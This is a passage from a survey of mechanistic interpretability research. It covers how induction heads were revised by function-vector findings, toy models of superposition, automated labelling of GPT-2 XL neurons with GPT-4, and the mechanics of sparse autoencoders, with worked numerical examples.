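Later studies also attribute the jump to gradual learning. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced the training of a small model to 19 quantities and found that three of them form the induction head. When the model could change only those three, the head emerged just as before, or slightly faster. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training examples that contribute most to induction heads are spread evenly across training. The heads continued to develop even with 95% of the training samples around the jump masked.

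The heads in an induction circuit change more during training than the 2022 account might suggest. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models with about a billion active parameters through ten checkpoints each. Induction circuits appeared within about the first 2% of training, but of all the heads in either the early or the final circuit, only about a third were in both. This turnover supports the warning by Olsson and colleagues that their case was stronger for the moment of the phase change than for the end of training.

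### Function vectors

The larger revision concerns how much induction heads matter. Many people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task and the model does the same task on a new case. For example, a prompt might list words with their opposites and end with a word whose opposite the model must supply. Olsson and colleagues knew of this meaning but measured in-context learning by the difference in loss because it was more general.

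Their results hinted that the choice of measure mattered. After the phase change, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model scored about the same, which the team found strange. A measure that barely separates these two models probably doesn't capture everything large models can do with examples in a prompt.

Meanwhile, two groups had proposed another mechanism, the function vector, in papers from 2023 and 2024. A function vector is a compact representation of a task that certain heads write into the residual stream. Adding the vector for "give the opposite" to a model's activations can make the model produce antonyms with no examples in the prompt. To find the heads responsible, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measure how much the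 probability of the right answer rises.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. Function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly on function vector score.

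This correlation can make ablation results misleading, because removing the strongest induction heads also removes some that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations while keeping the top heads of the other type. They tested few-shot accuracy on 19 language tasks, with ten examples per prompt. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still caused a large drop.

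The order was reversed for the difference in loss, the measure used in 2022. In models above 345 million parameters, this difference depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Olsson and colleagues' result therefore largely holds for the quantity they measured, but not for few-shot learning.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads had begun as induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Some heads scored high on induction early on, then lost that score as their function vector score rose, but none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a model, HAPAX, that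 developed function vector heads even though its training left it less dependent on previous-token heads, which is some evidence that induction may not be a necessary step.

The field has not settled on the new account. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) still treats the 2022 claim as corroborated, citing ablations by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing induction heads hurt performance on a range of tasks. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to the heads that do both jobs. The importance of induction heads may also depend on model design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models that gain layers during training, or apply the same layers repeatedly, rely more on induction heads.

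The two mechanisms may also be more similar than their names suggest. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identified "symbolic induction heads", which continue a pattern of abstract variables instead of particular tokens, and argued that their outputs can be viewed as function vectors. If so, Olsson and colleagues were partly right that induction extends to abstract patterns, although different heads perform much of this abstract induction.

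*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this in Gemma 2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. It used patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first, and ABB, where it repeats the second. With no examples in the prompt, adding a function vector raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. Ablating the symbolic induction heads then reduced ABA accuracy to 65% but left ABB at 89%. The vector could fully replace the heads' output for ABB but only partly for ABA, so the vector and the heads are not fully interchangeable.

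Function vector heads may themselves need to be divided. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that some candidate heads work against the correct answer, so ablating the whole group mixes opposing effects.

### What the revisions needed

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why their result differs from earlier ones: the measure, the overlap between the two types of head, and the size of the models. They consider the measure the most important. The difference in measure explains the conflict with Olsson and colleagues, but not the conflict with other researchers who had already used few-shot accuracy and still concluded that induction heads were essential. Besides Crosbie and Shutova, Yin and Steinhardt cite a 2023 study by Bansal and colleagues, which examined a model with 66 billion parameters, more than nine times the size of the largest model in the 2025 comparison.

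The Bansal study comes close to testing what compute can achieve without the concept. It had a much larger model and the relevant measure, but its ablations could not deliberately leave the function vector heads intact because nobody had described them yet. Running the missing ablations on Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model in 2022 would probably not have helped either, because with the measure the team was using, the results would most likely have supported the original claim.

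The decisive experiment did not have to wait for new hardware either, since one of the 12 models, the largest version of GPT-2 (1.6 billion parameters), had been public since 2019. But a new concept and a better measure would not have been enough on toy models. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two types of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. The difference became clear only in larger models that other organisations had already paid to train.

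## Superposition theory, 2022

The path expansion and the work on induction heads explained parts of attention, but MLP neurons remained hard to interpret because many are polysemantic. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be even rarer in large language models.

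Examining more neurons does not help if the network spreads each feature over many neurons and uses each neuron for many features. A researcher could describe every neuron and still not know the individual features, because each description would cover a mixture of them.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built very small networks that exhibit superposition and worked out when it occurs. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and some had written the 2021 framework.

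### A network with too little room

"Toy Models of Superposition" uses synthetic data generated from invented features, because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. High sparsity imitates language, where most features, such as a reference to one particular person, are absent from most texts.

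The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, compares h with every feature's direction. The network then adds a learned constant for each feature, the bias b, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

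L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, a network with m dimensions never benefits from representing more than m features, so it keeps the m most important ones and drops the rest. With the ReLU, representing more features can help, because the ReLU can remove some of the interference between overlapping directions.

### Five features in two dimensions

Take five equally important features and two dimensions. If the features are sparse enough, training arranges their directions as a regular pentagon. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.31 and the others by cos 144° = −0.81. Suppose feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are zero:

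| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Overlap | Output with no bias | Output with length 1.2 and bias −0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 (rounded) |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

The ReLU alone removes the negative interference. Removing the positive interference requires a negative bias, which also lowers the output for feature 1, so the directions have to be longer to compensate. Weak features are still underestimated. With the settings in the last column, feature 1 at half strength comes back as about 0.27 instead of 0.5. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained used only a slight negative bias, which is a compromise between leaving some positive interference and underestimating weak features.

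The arrangement fails when certain features occur together. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1 and there is no bias, the model reconstructs each as only 0.19, and it reconstructs feature 2, which is absent but lies between them, as 0.62. Sparse features seldom occur together. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active in about 2% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

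The pentagon also shows why reading one coordinate at a time fails. Suppose feature 1 points along the first axis. If the first coordinate of h is 0.31, then feature 2 or feature 5 could be active at full strength, or feature 1 could be active at 0.31. The second coordinate is needed to distinguish these cases, because it is 0.95 for feature 2, −0.95 for feature 5 and 0 for feature 1.

### When sharing pays

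Elhage and colleagues found that the arrangement changed in steps as they made the features sparser. In a version with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data gave the two most important features a dimension each and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

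The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, shows why the change is abrupt. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, let the features have importance 1 and I, and leave out the bias. The network can drop the second feature, with W = [1, 0], or store the two in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. The expected losses are:

Dropping: I·p/3

Sharing: (1 + I)·p²/6

Dropping a feature adds to the loss whenever that feature is active. Sharing adds to the loss only when both features are active, and each is then reconstructed too low by the smaller of the two values. The loss from sharing is therefore proportional to p². For I = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the loss is 0.017 from dropping and 0.046 from sharing. At p = 0.1, the losses are 0.0033 and 0.0018, so sharing is better. The two losses are equal at about p = 0.18, where the better solution switches abruptly from dropping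 to sharing as p falls.

Elhage and colleagues called this a phase change and found it both in calculations of this kind and in trained networks. Outside researchers repeated the experiments and added qualifications. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly and found that one of the transitions was smooth. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, found that the boundaries looked quite different with other activation functions.

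In a larger network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The team thought this geometry looked "too elegant to be true" and might be specific to the toy model.

Networks can also compute with features in superposition. The team trained 40 neurons to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. The exact method, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), needs two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features without sharing. With dense features, each neuron served a single feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, until all of them were. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had one main feature and several weaker ones. Researchers had seen something similar in language models, where a neuron's strongest activations often share a theme that the weaker ones don't.

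The theory also fits other observations. Polysemantic neurons are more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, which detect more specific and therefore rarer things. But researchers made these observations before the theory existed, so the observations support it less than a successful prediction would.

When there were far more features than dimensions, doubling the dimensions only doubled the number of features that the network learned. More training compute might therefore produce a larger model that represents more things but whose neurons are just as hard to read. "Toy Models of Superposition" left open whether superposition would disappear at some larger scale.

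### Ways to get rid of it

The theory turned the complaint that neurons are messy into a well-defined problem. Elhage and colleagues said that any method that could list all of a network's features would solve it. They wanted a complete list mainly for safety, because showing that a model contains no circuit for deception requires knowing that no feature was missed.

*Toy Models of Superposition* proposed training models without superposition, recovering the hidden directions from an ordinary model after training, or combining the two by reducing superposition during training so that the directions are easier to recover.

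Superposition was easy to remove from the toy models. Adding a penalty on the size of the activations eliminated it, but raised the loss. The team expected the increase in loss to be large in a real language model, because superposition may let a network behave like a much bigger one. Language models store information about people whose names make up far less than one token in a million, and giving each such person a neuron would be wasteful.

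Several of the same researchers had already tried this route on real language models. In *Softmax Linear Units*, published a few months earlier in 2022, they replaced the activation function in the MLPs with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax weight, which favours the largest values. If four neurons have the values (4, 0, 0, 0), the first keeps about 95% of its value. If they have the values (2, 2, 0, 0), the two active neurons each keep only 44%. This penalty on spreading a signal across neurons was meant to push each feature into its own neuron.

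SoLU partly worked. More neurons looked interpretable in blinded tests, but performance suffered until the researchers added layer normalisation after the activation function. This normalisation can restore a signal that SoLU has shrunk, so the network can keep using superposition. The researchers suspected that SoLU had made some features clearer while hiding others more deeply. The toy models suggest why it is hard to do better. When sparse features greatly outnumber neurons, a network without superposition can represent fewer of them, so training favours any workaround that preserves superposition.

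Later experiments on toy models gave more hopeful results. Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger changed the architecture and training method until every neuron served one feature, and reported that in some limits this might have no downside. Elhage and colleagues also saw promise in mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network on each input and so can have more neurons for the same compute.

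Recovering the directions after training does not affect the model's performance. The team recognised this as a known mathematical problem, sparse coding or dictionary learning, and other researchers soon took it up. But the team warned that a large language model might require a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and a search for at least a thousand times as many features as neurons. The idea therefore gave interpretability a use for analysis compute on a scale it had not needed before.

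### What was already known

Almost every part of the theory has a precursor. Barez and colleagues trace the idea that a network can spread a concept over many units to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work, and the methods for recovering sparse components to Olshausen and Field's 1996 work on sparse coding.

Research on compressed sensing had also shown that a short list of measurements can be enough to recover a much longer list if most of the longer list's entries are zero. If at most k of n entries are non-zero, the number of measurements has to grow at least in proportion to k·log(n/k). Elhage and colleagues used this result to calculate an upper limit on superposition in their toy model. If a fraction p of the features is active, the limit on features per dimension is proportional to 1/(p·log(1/p)). Reducing p from 1% to 0.1% raises this limit nearly sevenfold.

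The idea had also appeared in language research, where Arora and colleagues had proposed that the vector for a word with several senses, such as "tie", is a superposition of the vectors for the separate senses. They then suggested that word vectors are sparse combinations of a larger set of "atoms of discourse". The September 2022 edition of "Toy Models of Superposition" did not mention this work in its account of the idea's origins. A later edition calls the work the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that the team knew of, and thanks two researchers for pointing out related work the first edition had missed.

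*Zoom In* then used superposition to explain polysemantic neurons in 2020. The 2022 paper added an account of when to expect superposition and a network in which the researchers could show that it occurs, because they knew the features in advance. This was a smaller step than inventing the concept, but it let researchers test a method for finding features against a known answer, which no real language model could provide.

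### Fifteen parameters

The pentagon network has ten weights and five biases. The network with 400 features and 30 dimensions has 12,400 parameters, and a laptop from 2012 could have trained it. The team published code for some of the main figures as a notebook that runs in a web browser. Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, and several people working alone, reproduced parts of the results. The two at OpenAI said this was surprisingly easy.

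For some of the plots with ten features and five neurons, the team trained 1,000 copies of each network and kept the best, because training often got stuck in worse arrangements. The networks were so small that even 1,000 copies took little compute to train.

Lack of compute therefore does not explain the two years between *Zoom In* and the toy models, or the much longer gap since Arora's work. As with the residual-stream framework, the motivation came from larger models. The team began by trying to understand the cleanly interpretable neurons in them, and a network with fifteen parameters seemed worth studying only after people had seen both those neurons and the messy ones beside them.

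### Tests of linearity

The theory assumes that networks represent features as directions, in which case a linear probe should be able to recover them from a model's activations. An early challenge came from a transformer that Martin Wattenberg, one of the 2022 paper's authors, and his colleagues had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe could not recover the board state from the model's activations, but a small nonlinear network could.

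Olah suggested that the model might be using features other than the ones the probe was looking for. In a comment published with the later edition, Neel Nanda reports that linear probes then succeeded when he used them to tell whether a square held "my" colour or the opponent's, instead of black or white. This distinction is more useful to the model because it predicts moves for both players. Changing the activations along the directions the probes found also made the model choose moves that were legal on the altered board. These results support linearity more strongly than the observations about InceptionV1 do, because Olah made his prediction when the available evidence pointed against it. They do not show that the Othello model has more features than dimensions.

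Later toy models have supported other parts of the account. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used 1,000 features and found that nearly all of them had directions with lengths close to 0 or 1, so the network either represented a feature or left it out. More frequent features were more likely to be represented. The degree of superposition also changed with weight decay, a common training setting that controls the size of the weights. The 2022 team had considered how to control superposition the most important question in practice, and this result partly answers it, but only for toy models.

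### Circles and spokes

A more lasting revision concerns features that need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for them in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A feature with several dimensions might only combine simpler features that are independent, such as latitude and longitude, or that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Engels and colleagues called a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it in either of these ways.

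A circle is a natural candidate. If the days of the week are placed around one, about 51° apart, each day needs two coordinates. These are not independent, because knowing one narrows the other to two possible values. Engels and colleagues found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circles for sums such as "four days after Friday", where moving four steps around the circle gives Tuesday.

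Engels and colleagues did not reject superposition. They rewrote it so that an activation vector h is a sum of many sparse features, each of which may have several dimensions:

h = Σᵢ Vᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is a short list of numbers and Vᵢ is a matrix that places it in the activation space, nearly perpendicular to the other features. If every fᵢ is a single number, this is the original hypothesis. The circles are still linear in the sense that each lies in a flat, low-dimensional part of the space, but they contradict the assumption that one direction is always enough to represent a feature.

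Researchers still dispute whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues reported that phrases for earlier or later times of day shifted a weekday's representation towards the previous or next day, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubted this interpretation. Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

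They then tested whether the model used these positions. Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents time of day, but apparently not along the circle of weekdays.

When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation usually stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle as the uncertainty grew. These prompts therefore did not fill the gaps between days either. In ordinary web text, the weekday activations at first seemed widely scattered, but they formed seven clusters when Gupta and colleagues substituted all seven days into each context and subtracted that context's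 average.

Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) had earlier found that a model's behaviour changed smoothly when they moved its activations around a similar circle, which suggested a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues attribute the smoothness to where Wurgaft and colleagues intervened, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues made the same movement in an early layer, using the same prompts, the behaviour changed in steps, with little change near each weekday and rapid change in between.

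These results do not show that the weekdays are single directions after all, since seven separate states may still need a plane. They do suggest that a smooth curve drawn through a few known points can mislead readers about what a model represents between them. Gupta and colleagues also cite work from 2026 that found such circles can arise from correlations in the training data, and that a model may represent a concept in a circle without using the circle to calculate.

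Gupta and colleagues also note that the weekday names themselves account for much of the step-like pattern, and that researchers do not yet know how reliably this kind of test identifies discrete states. Weekdays are an easy case for their view because there are only seven. The team has not yet run the same tests on a concept that varies continuously, such as colour.

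## Labelling every neuron with a language model, 2023

Researchers were inspecting neurons by hand long before the toy models of superposition. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 that found neurons in older language networks tracking quotation marks, brackets and line length. Inspection by hand was too slow to cover a whole model, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They published the results in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023).

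The project is the closest thing to a test of what compute can achieve without a new unit of analysis. The team labelled every neuron even though superposition theory had already given reasons to doubt that most neurons have a single meaning.

### Explain, simulate, compare

The method involves three models. The subject is the model under study, here GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 served as both the explainer, which writes the explanations, and the simulator, which tests them. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, cite an estimate of 1.75 trillion parameters for GPT-4, more than a thousand times as many as the subject. The procedure for each neuron has four steps:

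1. Run the subject on many text excerpts and collect those that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Show these excerpts to the explainer, with the neuron's activation at every token, and ask for a short explanation. One result was "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s".
3. Give the simulator only the explanation and some text, and have it predict the neuron's activation at every token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the score, and 1 is perfect.

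Suppose a neuron has the activations 0, 8, 0, 0 and 4 on the five words "Our dog chased a car", and the explanation is "dogs". If the simulator predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.875. The score is high even though the explanation misses the neuron's weaker response to "car".

A more direct test replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the subject model's predictions change. Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation because this test took a lot of compute and the two methods gave reasonably similar results.

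### What 307,200 explanations were worth

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the 307,200 explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI described most of these neurons as "not very interesting". Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put the number of neurons scoring at least 0.8 at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total.

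Bills and colleagues also varied the size of each model in turn:

| Model made larger | Result |
|---|---|
| Explainer | Scores rose slowly, and GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people |
| Simulator | Simulations improved but stayed below human quality |
| Subject | Scores fell sharply |

OpenAI hoped that explanations would improve as AI models did, which is close to a bet on the bitter lesson. But the same progress produces larger models to explain, and larger models scored worse. OpenAI suggested that this might be because their later layers are harder to explain. If these trends continued, a laboratory that always used its best model to explain its newest one could fall further behind.

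The data also contain an error. According to the project's update notes, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the team ran GPT-2 with a slightly different activation function from the original. This barely affected the model's behaviour, but it changed the activation values that GPT-4 had to explain.

### Larger vision models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used people instead of GPT-4 to test whether larger models have units that are easier to understand. A unit is usually one output channel of a layer, which applies the same filter across the whole image. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

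The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. Of the more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed every quality check. Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, whatever its size or training data.

Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units. The two new images came from the extremes of each unit's range, which made the task as easy as possible. When the team repeated the experiment on two of the models with slightly less extreme images, accuracy dropped sharply. The participants had learned what activates a unit most, but much less about how it usually behaves. GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons were similarly limited, because it based them on the neurons' strongest activations.

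The study varied the models but not the method of analysis, so it cannot show whether more analysis compute would have helped. Zimmermann and colleagues had thought that larger models might have enough units to give each feature its own, without superposition, but they found no sign of this in models of up to 89 million parameters. They also acknowledge that their method assumes features line up with individual units, so larger models could have had clearer directions that the experiment did not detect.

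Human judgement is also expensive. The team estimated that covering GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. GPT-2 XL has more than forty times as many neurons, so automation was an obvious thing to try.

### Was the neuron the wrong unit?

The OpenAI project's failure does not show that neurons were the wrong thing to label, because GPT-4 may have been a weak explainer, the score may have been unreliable, or a short phrase may be too little to describe a neuron.

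Another experiment by Bills and colleagues provides the best evidence that the unit mattered. They started with random directions in the activation space of layer 10 and used the same procedure to explain and simulate each one. They then adjusted each direction so that its activations matched the simulation more closely, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Since only the unit had changed, a weak explainer or short explanations cannot fully account for the neurons' low scores.

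The comparison favours directions because the search optimised their score, while the neurons stayed as training had left them. The experiment shows that some directions are easy to describe, but those directions may play no part in the model's computation.

GPT-4's limits as an explainer probably lowered the scores somewhat, since people did better and larger explainers improved the results. But language models can often find a short description when one exists. Atkinson and Feucht describe a study by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues, who built artificial "text modules" that each responded to a known theme. Their automated method recovered the right description for 88% of the modules, and for about 67% when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the text it could use. Atkinson and Feucht caution that the choice of text may have made the test too easy.

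A more capable explainer may not be the best remedy. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model trained to describe its own internal features described them better than other explainer models did, including more capable ones.

The score was also unreliable, and it made the neurons look better understood than they were. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" and has the explanation "2000 and 2001". The score uses ten excerpts, five from among those that activate the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. If "2001" appears in 0.1% of excerpts, the chance that at least one random excerpt contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The explanation would therefore almost always get a perfect score, although half of what it predicts is wrong. Researchers later reused the scoring method on learned features,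 and EleutherAI, an AI research group, also found that it gives high scores to explanations that are too broad.

Huang and colleagues then audited 300 of the neurons that scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they wrote new sentences that matched its explanation and searched a large corpus for other text that activated it. On average, a neuron responded to only 64% of the examples that its explanation covered, and the explanation covered only 50% of the text that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia. A stricter score would therefore have left fewer than 1,700 well-explained neurons.

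Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identified neurons that affect behaviour. In one kind of test, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with some of its neurons set to the values they took for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the answer should change to 2001. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as random ones on most tasks, while neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the concept had far more. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by correlation accounted for 80% of the effect.

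This result is evidence against both the labels and the single neuron as a unit of analysis. The neurons contained usable information about these concepts, but GPT-4's explanations did not show where it was. The information was also spread over hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron changed the model's behaviour.

Limiting explanations to short phrases also mattered. OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons may be too complex to describe briefly, or may represent concepts for which people have no words. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes each neuron in a vision model as a weighted sum of several concepts. When simulated activations replaced the real ones, these descriptions scored more than three times as high as earlier descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to divide a neuron's strongest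 activations into separate themes, and refines a description of each theme by checking it against the neuron's activations.

As in the pentagon network, though, a neuron's activation alone does not show which of its meanings applies. Brief explanations can also be ambiguous. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contained the words "related to", and Huang and colleagues note that "pizza and related food items" could mean Italian food or pizza ingredients. They suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for writing explanations.

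Atkinson and Feucht concluded that the hard parts of interpretability are "primarily conceptual", because nobody knows which units to interpret or what form the interpretations should take. The evidence from 2023 mostly supports them, because better explainers and longer descriptions would have raised the scores without giving each neuron a single meaning.

### Neurons reconsidered

Later work has made neurons look more useful than they did in 2023. One approach is to train models whose neurons are easier to understand. Gao and colleagues did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The circuits they found often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, but greater sparsity made the models less capable. In a post with the same title, they call such models "extremely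 expensive to train and deploy" and doubt that the method will ever produce frontier models directly. A replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that the original study's way of isolating circuits can misrepresent how the model works.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returned instead to the neurons of an ordinary model, Llama 3.1 8B. It tested whether circuits made of neurons have to be larger than circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to find feature directions. In one task, the model had to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". The researchers ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. To test whether the kept neurons were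 sufficient, they measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived. About 200 neurons preserved almost all of it, so the neuron circuits were about as small as those made of autoencoder features.

Two changes produced this result, and neither required more compute. Arora and colleagues looked at the neurons before the MLP's second matrix mixes them together, whereas earlier comparisons had looked at the MLP's output. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's effect with RelP, which needs one backward pass through the network. The standard method used ten in their tests and was less accurate on these neurons.

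They then studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit for this question had 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. They also found a single neuron, labelled as related to state capitals, that could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. Huang and colleagues had found no neuron like this in GPT-2 XL.

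The labels came from a later version of the explain-and-simulate method. A language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions of each neuron, and a specially trained simulator determined which one best predicted the neuron's activations. Labelling every neuron became more useful once researchers had a good way to find the few hundred that mattered for a particular answer.

These results weaken the claim that neurons are the wrong unit, but they do not show that each neuron has one meaning. A small set of polysemantic neurons could be enough for one grammatical task. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they excluded 12 neurons by hand from the circuits in their case study. They also suggest that newer MLP designs, such as the one in Llama, may let a model store more features while keeping its activations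 sparse. If so, GPT-2 XL may have been a particularly hard model to label neuron by neuron.

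## The move to dictionary learning, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI relied on GPT-4's descriptions when it searched for directions to interpret in place of neurons. Dictionary learning instead uses only the activations. It assumes that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a much larger set, called the dictionary, and learns that set from a large sample of activations.

The basic method of dictionary learning dates from the 1990s. Researchers had applied it to a transformer by early 2021, but this did not change how the field worked. In autumn 2023, two teams published similar papers within weeks of each other, and dictionary learning became one of the main methods of mechanistic interpretability.

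### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to do this by way of a list of feature activations, most of which are zero and which is usually longer than the input. In *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), a paper from Anthropic, an activation vector x goes through two steps:

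f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder first subtracts a learned vector b_d, which starts out as a typical activation, so that f describes how x differs from b_d. Each row of W_e then measures how strongly one feature seems to be present, b_e raises or lowers the result, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds x from f. It multiplies each feature's direction, which is a column of W_d, by that feature's activation, adds up the results and adds b_d back.

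Training minimises this loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error, which keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The second is the sum of the feature activations times a constant λ, which penalizes using many features at once. Each column of W_d must have a length of 1, because otherwise the network could reduce the second term by pairing tiny activations with very long columns.

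Take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three features, whose directions are 120° apart. Let the rows of W_e equal these directions, and let b_d = (1, 1) and b_e = 0. For the activation x = (3, 1), subtracting b_d leaves (2, 0), and the encoder gives:

| Feature | Direction | Before ReLU | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1 | 0 |

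The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1), so the error is zero.

The squared error alone does not distinguish f = (2, 0, 0) from f = (3, 1, 1). The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every entry leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Whenever there are more features than neurons, many different lists fit equally well. With λ = 0.1, the second term is 0.2 for (2, 0, 0) and 0.5 for (3, 1, 1), so training favours the list with one active feature.

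The second term also makes the SAE slightly underestimate the features it finds. If feature 1 is the only one active, the loss is (2 − f₁)² + 0.1f₁, which is lowest at f₁ = 1.95 rather than 2.

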